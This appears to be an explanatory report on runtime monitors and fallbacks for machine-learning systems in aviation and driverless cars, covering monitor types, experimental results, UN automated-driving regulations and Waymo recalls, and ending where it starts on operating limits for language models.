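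An ODD monitor detects a departure only if somebody has written the limit down and a sensor can measure the condition. It accepts a takeoff in unusually warm air if the domain definition omits temperature, and a landing in fog if no instrument reports visibility. It can also fail when measurements are wrong, like the wrongly scaled altitude in the takeoff example. Hodge and colleagues mention a software module that assumes Celsius while the rest of the system uses Fahrenheit. The monitor also can't catch a mistake on an ordinary image from the middle of the domain, because all the measurements are normal.

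### Inputs unlike the training data

An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor compares each input with the training data. The one that Dario and colleagues built reduces an image to four numbers: its brightness, its saturation (the strength of its colours), its amount of edges and its entropy. Entropy measures how varied the grey levels are. If *p*(*i*) is the share of pixels with grey level *i*, the entropy is

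H = −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i).

An image with a single grey level has an entropy of 0, and an image with equal shares of all 256 grey levels has an entropy of 8. Low contrast reduces entropy.

The researchers computed these four numbers for every training image and fitted a curve to the distribution of each. They set cutoffs at the extremes of each curve, for example at the outermost 1%. In operation, the monitor rejects an image if any of its four numbers is beyond a cutoff.

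This method takes little compute, but it does not measure what the image shows. A lorry parked on the runway hardly changes the average brightness. To detect unfamiliar content, developers need a monitor that can interpret images, such as an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild the training images and rebuilds unfamiliar ones poorly. But an autoencoder is also learned and has its own unexplained failures. OOD monitors also do not measure what the model can do, so they accept the misclassified frog and reject the washed-out cat that the CIFAR-10 network labelled correctly.

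### Signs of error in the model

An out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor looks for signs that the model has made a mistake, so it works only after the model has processed at least part of the input. Many methods published as OOD detectors examine the model's internal activity or its output, and Dario and colleagues reclassify these as OMS monitors. When internal activity looks abnormal, nobody can be sure whether the input was strange or the model misread an ordinary one.

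The runway system's OMS monitor uses box abstraction. The researchers ran the detector on its training images and recorded the numbers in its last layer before the output, keeping only those from correct detections. They sorted these into groups and defined a box for each group by the smallest and largest value of each number. If a group's first number ranges from 2 to 5 and its second from 1 to 3, a new detection with the values 4 and 2 is inside the box, and one with the values 6 and 2 is outside. The monitor rejects detections that are outside every box.

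Other OMS monitors reject low-confidence outputs, or run several versions of a model and reject inputs on which the versions disagree. Some check whether the outputs are plausible, for example whether an object disappears between two frames of video. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes a monitor that raises an alarm when a detected object has a size or position that is not on a stored list. This monitor needs no access to the network's internals.

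An OMS monitor can fail when an error looks like a correct result. A detector that marks a taxiway as the runway in every frame with high confidence gives consistent outputs, even though they are wrong.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

A monitor that rejects everything lets no errors through, so engineers have to measure what it refuses as well as what it catches. Dario and colleagues use three measures, each a share of all images:

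- Safety gain (SG) is the share on which the model is wrong and the monitor rejects the result.
- Residual hazard (RH) is the share on which the model is wrong and the monitor accepts the result.
- Availability cost (AC) is the share on which the model is right and the monitor rejects the result.

The safety gain and residual hazard add up to the model's own error rate. The monitor accepts a share 1 − SG − AC of the images, so the error rate among the results that reach the pilot is

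RH / (1 − SG − AC).

Random refusal is a useful baseline. A monitor that rejected half of all images at random would halve the residual hazard, but the error rate among accepted images would stay the same.

### The runway experiment

Dario and colleagues combined all three monitors with a small, fast detector that draws a box around the runway. The ODD monitor checks each case first, followed by the OOD monitor. The detector then runs, and the OMS monitor checks the result. The researchers counted a box as correct only if its overlap with the true box was at least 70% of the area the two covered together, whereas most applications require 50%. They counted an image as an error if the detector missed a runway or reported a false one.

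The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways, none of which the detector had trained on. Without monitors, the detector made errors on 20.2% of the images. The table gives results as percentages of all images, except in the last column, which is calculated from the others.

| Monitors | Errors caught (SG) | Errors missed (RH) | Correct results refused (AC) | Error rate among accepted images |
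|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2 |
| ODD | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6 |
| OOD | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9 |
| OMS | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1 |
| ODD + OOD | 7.4 | 12.7 | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| ODD + OMS | 7.4 | 12.7 | 20.3 | 17.6 |
| OOD + OMS | 7.1 | 13.1 | 20.2 | 18.0 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7 |

With all three monitors, the share of images with an undetected error fell by almost half, from 20.2% to 10.5%. But the monitors refused 40.8% of all images, including 31.1% that the detector had right and only 9.7% that it had wrong. Among the 59.2% they accepted, the detector was still wrong on 17.7%, so a pilot who sees a result on the display would have only slightly more reason to trust it than without monitors.

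The monitors caught errors on 9.7% of all images. Refusing 40.8% of the images at random would have caught errors on 8.2% (0.408 × 20.2%), so most of the reduction in hazard came from refusing many images rather than from identifying the ones with errors.

Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other, since the combined safety gain is close to the sum of the separate gains. This is weak evidence, because monitors that refused images at random would seldom refuse the same ones, so their gains would also be nearly additive.

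The detector was wrong on 38% of the images that the OMS monitor refused, compared with about 22% of those refused by each of the other two monitors. Adding the OOD monitor to the other two caused another 13% of images to be refused but did not lower the error rate among those accepted.

The ODD monitor is designed to enforce the specification, so it correctly refused the test images outside the landing cone, about a fifth of the total, even though the detector did almost as well on them as on the rest. Those refusals lowered availability in the test, but an aircraft on a normal approach should seldom be outside the cone, so the monitor would probably refuse much less in service.

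### Fog, blur and noise

In a second experiment, the researchers corrupted the same images in five ways, each at three strengths. The recorded position of the aircraft stayed the same, so the ODD monitor could not detect any of the changes. These are the results at the greatest strength, again as percentages of all images:

| Corruption | Detector's errors | Missed by OOD monitor | Correct results refused by OOD monitor | Missed by OMS monitor |
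|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 60.5 | 0 | 39.5 | 40.1 |
| Defocus blur | 61.6 | 0 | 38.4 | 48.6 |
| Fog | 29.3 | 1.2 | 66.6 | 21.3 |
| Frosted blur | 40.7 | 12.4 | 43.3 | 32.4 |
| Noise | 81.6 | 0 | 18.4 | 76.9 |

The OOD monitor rejected every image with strong brightening, and every image with medium or strong defocus blur or noise, so it left no errors in those conditions. In the heaviest fog, the detector was still right on 71% of images, but the monitor rejected 95%.

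The same monitor largely failed to detect frosted blur, which imitates the view through textured glass. At medium strength, this blur nearly doubled the detector's error rate, to 38.6%, but the monitor rejected 19.4% of the images, barely more than the 19.1% it rejected without the blur. Frosted blur mostly moves pixels a short distance, so it probably left the four measured properties almost unchanged.

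Dario and colleagues consider a high refusal rate acceptable for abnormal images, because such corruption is rare in practice. That is reasonable for a broken camera, and the written domain excludes fog anyway, but it doesn't justify the refusals on uncorrupted images. The researchers conclude that the availability they achieved is too low for safety-critical systems, and that the loss of availability remains a major open problem for all three kinds of monitor.

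The monitors were deliberately kept simple to illustrate the framework, so better ones might refuse less. Improving the detector alone would not solve the problem. Suppose a detector errs on one image in 1,000, and its monitor catches 90% of errors and refuses only 1% of correct results. Out of 100,000 images, the monitor refuses 90 errors and 999 correct results, so about 92% of its refusals are false alarms.

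### Flight tests above a landing site

The German Aerospace Center has tested monitors on a real aircraft. In *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) consider an air taxi that uses a camera to check for people on its landing site. In October 2022, they simulated this scenario by flying a six-rotor drone over mannequins.

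The detector's domain covered heights of 20 to 50 metres, speeds of up to 10 metres per second, camera angles within 10 degrees of vertical, and positions inside a set area. The monitor calculated height by subtracting the ground elevation on a map from the satellite navigation altitude. Several of the twelve flights went outside the domain by design, for example at a height of 80 metres or with the camera tilted by 45 degrees.

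The flights produced 6,993 images. The researchers labelled a random sample of 587, which showed 684 mannequins. Across all 587 images, 74% of the detector's reports were correct, and it found 51% of the mannequins. Counting only the images from inside the domain raised these figures to 96% and 87%.

This is a much larger improvement than the ODD monitor brought in the runway experiment. The likely reason is that the drone's limits concern conditions that strongly affect the detector, and the test flights went far beyond those limits. A person seen from 80 metres covers about a quarter as many pixels as from 40 metres. By contrast, many of the runway images outside the landing cone were probably only slightly outside it. The benefit of an ODD monitor therefore depends on how much worse the model performs outside the written limits and how often the system operates there.

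Even inside the domain, the detector missed 13% of the mannequins. It could process up to 15 images per second, but successive images from a hovering taxi would be very similar, so if it missed someone in one image, it might well miss them in the next.

On the last flight, the team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to simulate a blurred camera. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly differed from their values on the other flights, but the edge measure never exceeded 0.01. On flights inside the domain without the tape, it was never below 0.1. A monitor that measured only the other three properties would probably have accepted the blurred images.

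The system showed the monitors' findings to a human operator, and the monitors were not connected to the autopilot. In the planned design, a warning light comes on and a counter shows how many images the monitors have rejected in the past 30 seconds, so the pilot can decide whether to abort.

### Predicting an exit before it happens

An alarm that goes off only when the system leaves its domain may come too late. A car entering fog at speed, for example, needs time to slow down. *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* (Torfah, Junges and colleagues, 2021) describes how to learn a monitor that gives advance warning.

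They tested the method on TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway. Its neural network uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline. The aircraft had to get within 2.5 metres of the centreline in the first 10 seconds and stay there. The researchers built the monitor as follows:

1. They described the possible conditions, including the time of day, cloud, rain, and the aircraft's starting position and heading.
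2. They sampled from these conditions and ran 500 simulations.
3. They kept only the information that a real aircraft could reliably obtain in operation, and left out the camera images and the network's output.
4. They cut each simulation into short segments and labelled each segment by what happened later. Starting five time steps after the segment, they checked the next ten steps, and called the segment safe if the aircraft met the requirement in at least eight of them.
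5. They trained a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, to predict the labels. They weighted the training so that the tree would give more false alarms but miss fewer dangerous cases.

The five-step gap is the prediction horizon. Engineers usually set it to the time the system needs to carry out its contingency plan. A longer horizon leaves more time to act, but also more time for conditions to change after the forecast.

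The first monitor raised the alarm mainly on clear afternoons, when the aircraft's shadow caused errors in the network's output. But the aircraft still often swerved near the markers 1,000 feet along the runway, where black skid marks covered the centreline. The monitor's list of conditions did not include skid marks. When the researchers added them, the new monitor learned to switch to a safer controller after ten time steps on a marked stretch, and to switch back afterwards. The researchers found the missing condition only because they tested the aircraft with its monitor and investigated the remaining failures.

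*Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees*, a bachelor's thesis by Cluitmans (2025), tests a variation of the framework that Torfah and colleagues developed. In its simulations, a car had to avoid a parked car, and an alarm made it brake. Cluitmans measured how often the car still crashed and how often the alarm went off. Both measures are necessary, because a car whose alarm always sounds will never crash, and an alarm that correctly predicts a crash can still leave too little room to brake. In simple scenes, the decision trees kept crashes very rare with a stable rate of alarms. In more complex scenes, they fitted their training examples too closely and raised far too many alarms.

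A monitor can also predict an exit without learning from simulations, by extrapolating from the system's recent movement. *Predictive Monitoring of Black-Box Dynamical Systems* estimates future states from how fast past ones were changing. Suppose an aircraft's distance from the centreline has grown from 1.0 to 1.3 to 1.7 metres. If the increases keep growing at the same rate, the next values are 2.2 and 2.8 metres, so the monitor can warn two steps before the aircraft passes 2.5 metres. This approach does not require knowing why the aircraft is drifting, but it cannot warn of a skid mark until the drift has started.

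### Confidence that depends on conditions

Each monitor in the runway experiment makes a separate yes-or-no decision, which discards information. An image slightly outside one limit may be safe if the model shows no sign of trouble, and an image within every limit may be unsafe if several conditions are near their worst.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, combine such evidence into one probability. Their example is a self-parking car that must not hit pedestrians. They start from a hazard, such as failing to detect an obstacle, and trace its causes back to measurable conditions such as rain, fog, light and speed. They turn these causes into a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each item's probability depends on the items leading to it. The network also accounts for how well the training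 data cover the relevant situations, how thorough the testing was and how uncertain the model is. To measure the model's uncertainty, they run it repeatedly with random parts switched off and see how much the answers vary. As the car drives, the system enters the current sensor readings into the network and recalculates its confidence.

A simple calculation shows why the combination helps. Suppose that a detector is right 99% of the time in clear weather and 80% of the time in fog. Suppose also that its answers vary little in 95% of the cases it gets right and in 50% of those it gets wrong. If its answers vary little on a clear day, the probability that it is right is

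(0.99 × 0.95) / (0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.50) = 99.5%.

In fog, the same sign of confidence corresponds to a probability of only 88%. If the model's answers vary a lot, the probability is still 91% in clear weather but falls to 29% in fog. A monitor with a single cutoff for the model's uncertainty would treat clear weather and fog alike.

The calculation assumes that the model's uncertainty is equally informative in both kinds of weather, which may not be true. A Bayesian network can include separate figures for fog, but somebody has to supply them. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, who have built a proof of concept, take the initial figures from experts and propose refining them with data from simulation or operation.

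They also use decision trees to refine the limits of the domain from simulations. Under one resulting rule, with fog and the angle of the sun in the same ranges, the car is inside its domain when its headlights are dim and outside it when they are brighter. This may be due to glare or a quirk of the simulations, and an engineer would have to find out which before relying on the rule.

Another way to limit the availability cost is to give the monitor alternatives to refusal. Luque-Cerpa, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Contextual Runtime Monitors for Safe AI-Based Autonomy*, consider a car with several learned controllers, of which one may be better in rain and another at night. Their monitor estimates the probability that controller *c* will break a safety rule in conditions *ξ* as

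P(violation) = σ(θ_c · ξ),

where σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1 and θ_c is a set of weights for that controller. The monitor learns the weights by trying controllers in different conditions and recording violations. In operation, it chooses the controller with the lowest estimated risk, and uses a verified fail-safe controller if none can be trusted. Averaging the controllers' outputs could instead let the ones that are bad in rain spoil the output of the one that is good in it.

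In two simulated driving scenarios, this monitor improved safety and performance compared with methods that ignored the conditions. The researchers also prove a limit on how much riskier its choices can be than the best possible ones. The proof assumes that the true risk follows the formula, so the limit doesn't cover risk from conditions the monitor doesn't measure.

### When the monitor fails with the model

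A monitor can also fail, and people who rely on it need to know when it will. If a model and its monitor each fail once in 1,000 cases and their failures are unrelated, both fail on the same case once in a million. But if the monitor fails on half of the inputs that defeat the model, both fail once in 2,000 cases, which is 500 times as often.

The OMS monitor in the runway experiment shows how such joint failures can arise. On uncorrupted images, it missed 80% of the detector's errors. Under the strongest noise, the detector's error rate rose to 81.6%. If the monitor had still missed 80% of errors, the residual hazard (the share of images with an uncaught error) would have been about 65%, but it was 76.9%. The monitor did worse than chance under this noise. It refused 13.2% of the noisy images and caught errors on 4.7% of all noisy images, while refusing the same number at random would have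 caught errors on 10.8%.

Dario and colleagues explain that an OMS monitor depends on the model's internal workings, so whatever disturbs the model can also disturb the monitor. This monitor's design probably made the problem worse, because it checks the numbers behind each box the detector draws and may have nothing to check if noise makes the detector miss the runway completely. The researchers therefore recommend first removing clearly abnormal images with an OOD monitor, then using the OMS monitor for finer decisions about the rest.

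Torfah and colleagues reduce the risk of joint failure by giving the monitor different information from the model. The TaxiNet monitor uses the weather and the time of day because a fault that corrupts the camera image would not affect them. For the same reason, such a monitor can't detect that the camera is dirty. The runway system's ODD monitor has the same weakness. Noise did not affect it, so it accepted the noisy images just as it would have accepted clean ones. Even monitors with separate sensors can fail together with the model if they share a computer or a power supply. Torens and colleagues did not use separate hardware for the model and the monitor in their flight tests, though they note that it matters for certification.

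A learned monitor also depends on its training data. Statistical guarantees for such monitors establish that, with enough simulations, the monitor will probably be right in most cases, but only if the cases in operation resemble the simulated ones. The model itself relies on the same assumption, and it needs a monitor because that assumption can fail.

Adding a second monitor to watch the first helps only if the last component in the chain is simple enough for people to verify. Explicit rules and small decision trees have this advantage. *Certified Control* takes the idea further by having the main controller supply evidence that its proposed action is safe, such as measurements from a laser scanner. The monitor only has to check this evidence, which is easier than interpreting the whole scene. The paper reports tests of the design in simulation and on a small racing car.

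Torfah and colleagues argue that a monitor must be more trustworthy than the system it protects. They would still accept a few missed dangers and somewhat more false alarms, because a monitor that never missed a danger would usually raise so many false alarms that people would start to ignore it. They would also search in simulation for cases in which the system fails despite its monitor.

A correct alarm also does not specify what the system should do. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) gives the example of a monitor that detects when a car's brakes have weakened. The car could brake earlier from then on, keep to less hazardous conditions or stop altogether, and the monitor alone cannot determine which it should do.

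## What a system must do at the boundary: fallbacks, rules and robotaxi recalls

When a monitor detects that a system is leaving its operational design domain (ODD), the system needs a fallback. It can hand control to a person, switch to a simpler controller, or bring itself to a minimal risk condition, which for a car usually means stopping. The main difference between levels 3 and 4 on SAE International's scale of driving automation is that level 3 requires a person in the car to be ready to take over on request, while a level 4 car has to reach a minimal risk condition without help.

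A fallback has its own operating envelope. It must work in the conditions where the main system fails, but fog, floods and broken sensors are also hard for people and simple controllers.

### Handing control to a person

A driver taking over from an automated system has to notice the request, look up, work out what is happening on the road and reach the controls. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) measured how long this took 26 people in a driving simulator at 70 miles per hour. The drivers resumed control after between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, in which time a car at that speed covers about 60 to 800 metres. There was no emergency, so some drivers may not have hurried. But a driver who does hurry may take the wheel before understanding the situation.

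UN Regulation No. 157, an earlier rule for cars that keep themselves in lane on motorways, normally gives the driver at least 10 seconds to take over before the car begins to stop by itself. That works when the car's operating domain ends at a known motorway exit, because the car can warn the driver well in advance. But a car travelling at 70 miles per hour reaches a fog bank 100 metres ahead in about three seconds.

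Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that an operator who steps in only when the automation fails gets little practice but has to deal with the hardest cases. Better automation makes this worse, because the operator steps in less often.

In October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed detailed rules for handovers, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. A driver would count as engaged only if they were physically in a position to work the controls and had responded appropriately to the handover. The test of where they were looking would accept several areas relevant to driving instead of just one. The car would switch off any films or games it was offering. It would give up control gradually as the driver took over, and could take control back if the driver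 was not handling the car safely. If the driver was still not engaged when time ran out, the car would cancel the handover and stop.

### Switching to a simpler controller

Engineers can verify a controller that only brakes in a straight line far more thoroughly than a neural network that drives. They can therefore let the network drive while it works well and have a monitor switch to the simple controller when it does not. The safety argument then depends mostly on the monitor and the backup, which are small enough to check. TaxiNet, the experimental taxiing system, used this arrangement near skid marks.

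The switch has to happen while the backup can still prevent an accident. If a car travels at speed *v*, the switch takes time *t* and the backup brakes at a constant rate *a*, the car needs a distance of

d = vt + v²/(2a)

to stop. At 20 metres per second, with half a second for the switch and braking at 5 metres per second squared, that is 10 + 40, or 50 metres. If the monitor waits until an obstacle is 45 metres away, the backup will brake exactly as its designers proved it would and still hit the obstacle at about 25 km/h.

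The proof also holds only under the conditions it assumes. On a wet road that allows only half the braking, the car needs 90 metres to stop, so a backup that engineers verified for dry roads may fail in the rain that triggered the switch. The backup may also rely on the camera or power supply whose failure caused the alarm. And a controller that can only brake cannot move the car off a railway crossing.

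### When stopping is dangerous

The United Nations rules use the term "mitigated risk condition", which is a weaker claim than "minimal risk condition". Stopping removes the danger of driving on, but it can create another, depending on where the car stops. Under proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the car should end up fully stopped with its parking brake on, possibly with its hazard lights flashing. It may stop in its lane, on the shoulder, off the highway or in the nearest parking space. Stopping in the lane is the easiest of these and, on a fast road, probably the most dangerous.

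To choose the right fallback, a car has to assess its situation correctly, and that assessment may be what has failed. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi braked but hit her. It then misclassified the crash as a side impact and began to pull over as its fallback, dragging her about 20 feet. The car should have stayed where it was, although pulling over is usually safer than stopping in the lane.

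Aircraft have even fewer options. A car can stop almost anywhere within seconds, but an air taxi must first reach a place to land, and its system may no longer be able to land it.

### The legal status of the United Nations rules

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body, adopted UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes them as the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. The two texts belong to different treaties, but *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, reports that they share their technical requirements.

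Regulation No. 185 comes under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise one another's vehicle approvals. It was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) gave members six months to object in a notice dated 30 July, and the regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of them do. It will therefore probably take effect at the end of January 2027, although UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported in June that the rules would enter into force in about a month.

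Global Technical Regulation No. 26 comes under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, but does not change any country's law by itself. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), each member is expected to begin incorporating all or part of such a regulation, and must give its reasons in writing if it cannot. The law firm Sidley Austin thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its own regulations (*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance, and is taking comments until 31 July 2027.

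Other large markets also have binding rules. The European Union has had approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. China published a mandatory standard on 30 July 2026, which will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the standard requires a level 3 car to carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre if the person fails to take over, and to be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre.

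### What the rules require at the boundary

The January 2026 draft, as Sidley reads it, requires manufacturers to describe the ODD by its geographical limits, road types, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users. ISO 34503 uses much the same headings. Draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) would let a manufacturer extend its service to a new area without changing the ODD if the area falls within the existing limits and the manufacturer has considered the conditions there. The guidance treats areas with different traffic laws or driving behaviour separately.

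The system must manage the boundaries of its domain safely and move to a minimal risk condition where necessary. The regulation specifies when a car must move to that condition, but not how, or where it should end up. In April 2026, SAE International proposed that the guidance make clear that features with and without a human fallback must both aim to stop in a safe place after leaving the domain, while obeying traffic rules. For features that depend on a person, AUTOCRYPT reports that the car must check that the person is ready and must reach a safe state by itself if nobody responds. The October proposals would add an explicit rule for when the time to respond runs out, so the countries behind them evidently thought the adopted text was not clear enough.

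Other duties are just as general. The draft provides that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision", but it sets no numerical limits. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March that the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on tests with pass marks.

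A safety case is a structured argument that a system is free from unreasonable risk. A manufacturer might claim that its car stops safely when rain exceeds the written limit, explain why, and support the claim with simulations, track tests and drives on public roads. The manufacturer must also show that its simulations are credible, and run a safety management system that independent auditors inspect periodically.

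This approach suits a technology whose hazards differ between designs, and manufacturers would soon train their systems to pass a fixed test. It also gives the manufacturer a lot of discretion. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, objected in its comments on the draft that comparing the system with a "competent and careful human driver" is not enough without objective criteria. It warned that without independent assessment, a safety case could become a documentation exercise in which the manufacturer alone decides whether its car is safe enough. The objection matters most in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, whereas in Europe an authority has to approve them before sale.

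After launch, manufacturers must promptly notify authorities of critical occurrences, report other significant events within a short period and periodically describe wider trends. Each vehicle must record safety-related data. Consumer Reports wants American crash reports to state whether the system was outside its ODD, whether it had asked a person to intervene or begun a minimal risk manoeuvre, and whether remote staff were involved. Without those details, an investigator can't tell whether the problem was a badly defined ODD or a failed fallback.

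The reporting rules require a manufacturer to report a car that fails to reach its minimal risk condition when it needs to. But SAE International noted in April, in a proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), that the text does not require a report when the car reaches that condition in an unsafe place, or when it gets into conflict with other traffic on the way. Parking across a fire station's exit, for example, could therefore count as a successful fallback for a robotaxi.

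The European Commission has suggested adding measures that give warning before anyone is hurt. In a set of American driving records with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with an area under the curve of 0.883, and time to collision scored 0.832. Guessing would score 0.5. Either measure could show that a fleet is having trouble in a particular condition before it has crashed there many times, but neither would detect a car heading for deep water on an empty road.

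### The San Antonio flood

Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, has supplied most of the public evidence on how driverless cars behave at the edge of their operating domains. When a car has a problem there, its maker may have defined the domain too broadly, the car may have failed to detect that it was leaving the domain, or it may have detected this and responded badly.

On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with NHTSA, states that the car detected water that might be impassable and drove on at reduced speed. The flood swept the car into a creek, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo recalls its fleet of robotaxis*. Nobody was hurt.

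Waymo restricted its service the same day, and its safety board decided on a recall four days later. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles with Waymo's fifth- or sixth-generation driving system, and the company estimated that all of them had the defect. According to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), the software could let a car "slow and then drive into standing water" on higher-speed roads.

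Waymo owns the whole fleet, so no private owners had to take cars to a garage. On the day of the accident, it applied an interim remedy to every car by tightening the weather limits on its service and changing the cars' maps. Together, these changes kept the cars off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report, and NHTSA told it to describe that remedy in an amended report.

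The car had detected the water, so the main failure was in its response. Waymo's report gives no cause. The software may have weighed the danger of the water against the danger of stopping on a fast road, but that is a guess. The UN draft requires a system to "detect and respond to" relevant objects and events, and this car did both. A rule this general is not specific enough to determine whether slowing down was an adequate response.

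The interim remedy instead addressed the accident by restricting the domain. This made sense as a first step, because a company can shrink a domain in a day, while a new response to floods takes longer to design and test. But the restrictions also rule out trips on which the car would have met no water, and they work only for floods that somebody can anticipate from the weather and the map. If a water main bursts on a dry day, a car with only the interim remedy still depends on the response that failed in San Antonio.

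### Freeway construction zones

According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the second recall of 2026 involved cars in Phoenix that failed to recognise signs closing a freeway ramp and drove past them into planned construction zones. This happened once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them.

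On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. Waymo attributed this to the software failing to recognise the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. It restricted freeway driving again the next day and decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles.

In Phoenix, the cars did not detect that they had left their operating domain. Their sensors should have been enough to read the signs, but the closures were also planned, so Waymo could in principle have known about them before the cars set out. A domain monitor that relies only on what a car can see misses that information. In the Bay Area, the response was also at fault, at least in the cases where a rule for avoiding one hazard took priority and led the car into another.

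The April measures did not prevent the May events because they dealt with closed ramps, and the Bay Area cars entered from an adjacent lane that was still open. Engineers who block one way for a system to leave its operating domain may miss others, and testing the first fix does not reveal them.

The final remedy changed the software as well as the operating rules. Cars now recognise construction zones better, prioritise them more appropriately and slow down when they may be in one. Slowing down is useful because the car doesn't have to be certain it is in a zone. Waymo also made more remote assistance available to cars that have entered one. It resumed freeway service on 25 June, and every driverless car had the new software four days later.

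Robotaxis with the same software tend to fail together, as these seven did when they made the same kind of mistake on one day, whereas human drivers misread a row of cones in different ways and at different times. The European Commission proposed in October that the UN rules require an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (December 2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus, or were about to, and then drove on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. School buses are an ordinary part of city traffic, so the cars made this mistake inside their domain, and a fallback that starts only when a car leaves its domain would not have helped.

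### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo cars stopped at junctions and in the street, some long enough to add to the congestion, and the company suspended its service.

Waymo explained in a blog post three days later that its software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions on the day of the power cut. But they sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go, and so many requests came in at once that they piled up. Waymo had introduced these checks when its fleet was much smaller.

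Each car could recognise and handle dark traffic lights, which were inside its domain. Asking for confirmation was a cautious response that worked well for one car, but it failed when many cars asked at once because they shared a limited number of staff. Suppose 30 staff can each answer one request a minute. If the cars send 20 requests a minute, they get prompt answers. If a power cut raises that to 90, the backlog grows by 60 every minute, and after ten minutes a new request waits 20 minutes for an answer.

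The domain was incomplete because a description of streets, weather and traffic leaves out how many other cars need help at the same moment, and that number determined whether the fallback worked. After the power cut, Waymo planned to give its cars information about outages so that they could proceed more decisively. This reduces the number of requests for remote help, but it also removes a human check in an unusual situation. In October 2026, the United Kingdom suggested that regulators consider requirements for how a car should behave when expected remote support does not arrive.

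### The crash record

These cases come from a fleet that crashes less often than human drivers do. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), researchers at Waymo, compared crashes in the first 56.7 million miles its cars drove with no one at the wheel to estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had about 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians.

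The authors had a stake in the result, but a difference of that size is hard to explain by the choice of comparison. The estimate for the most serious crashes is less precise because there were few of them. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so 56.7 million miles is too few to compare deaths usefully.

The data end in January 2025 and cover ordinary streets, not freeways, so they contain no evidence about freeway construction zones. Floods and power cuts are rare, so they have little effect on an average over millions of miles. A count of injury crashes also leaves out the empty car in the creek and the cars that blocked junctions in San Francisco.

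## Setting operating limits for general-purpose models

An operational design domain (ODD) can restrict a car to driving in rainfall of at most 2.5 millimetres per hour and at speeds of at most 70 km/h. Language models have no obvious equivalent of these limits. People ask the same model to draft a contract, fix a program and explain a rash, and it accepts anything they can type. An agent built on such a model also reads web pages and files that nobody chose in advance, and its own actions affect what it reads next.

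### The argument against a domain for the model

An ODD depends on a list of measurable conditions that affect whether the system succeeds, and nobody has such a list for open-ended text. A general-purpose model also has no single task, so there is no single standard of success for judging whether a condition matters. By this argument, nobody can state where the model's domain ends or show that tests have covered it.

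The main obstacle is that messages to a chatbot have no common structure, rather than that there are so many possible messages. A message of 20 words from a vocabulary of 50,000 can take about 10⁹⁴ forms. A runway camera can deliver far more different images than that, but six ranges were enough to define the landing cone because every image shows an approach to a runway. In a question to a chatbot about a drug dose, changing the single word "adult" to "infant" completely changes the right answer. Length and language are easy to measure but are poor predictors of whether an answer will be right. The demand ratings in *General Scales* are better predictors, though another language model has to assign them.

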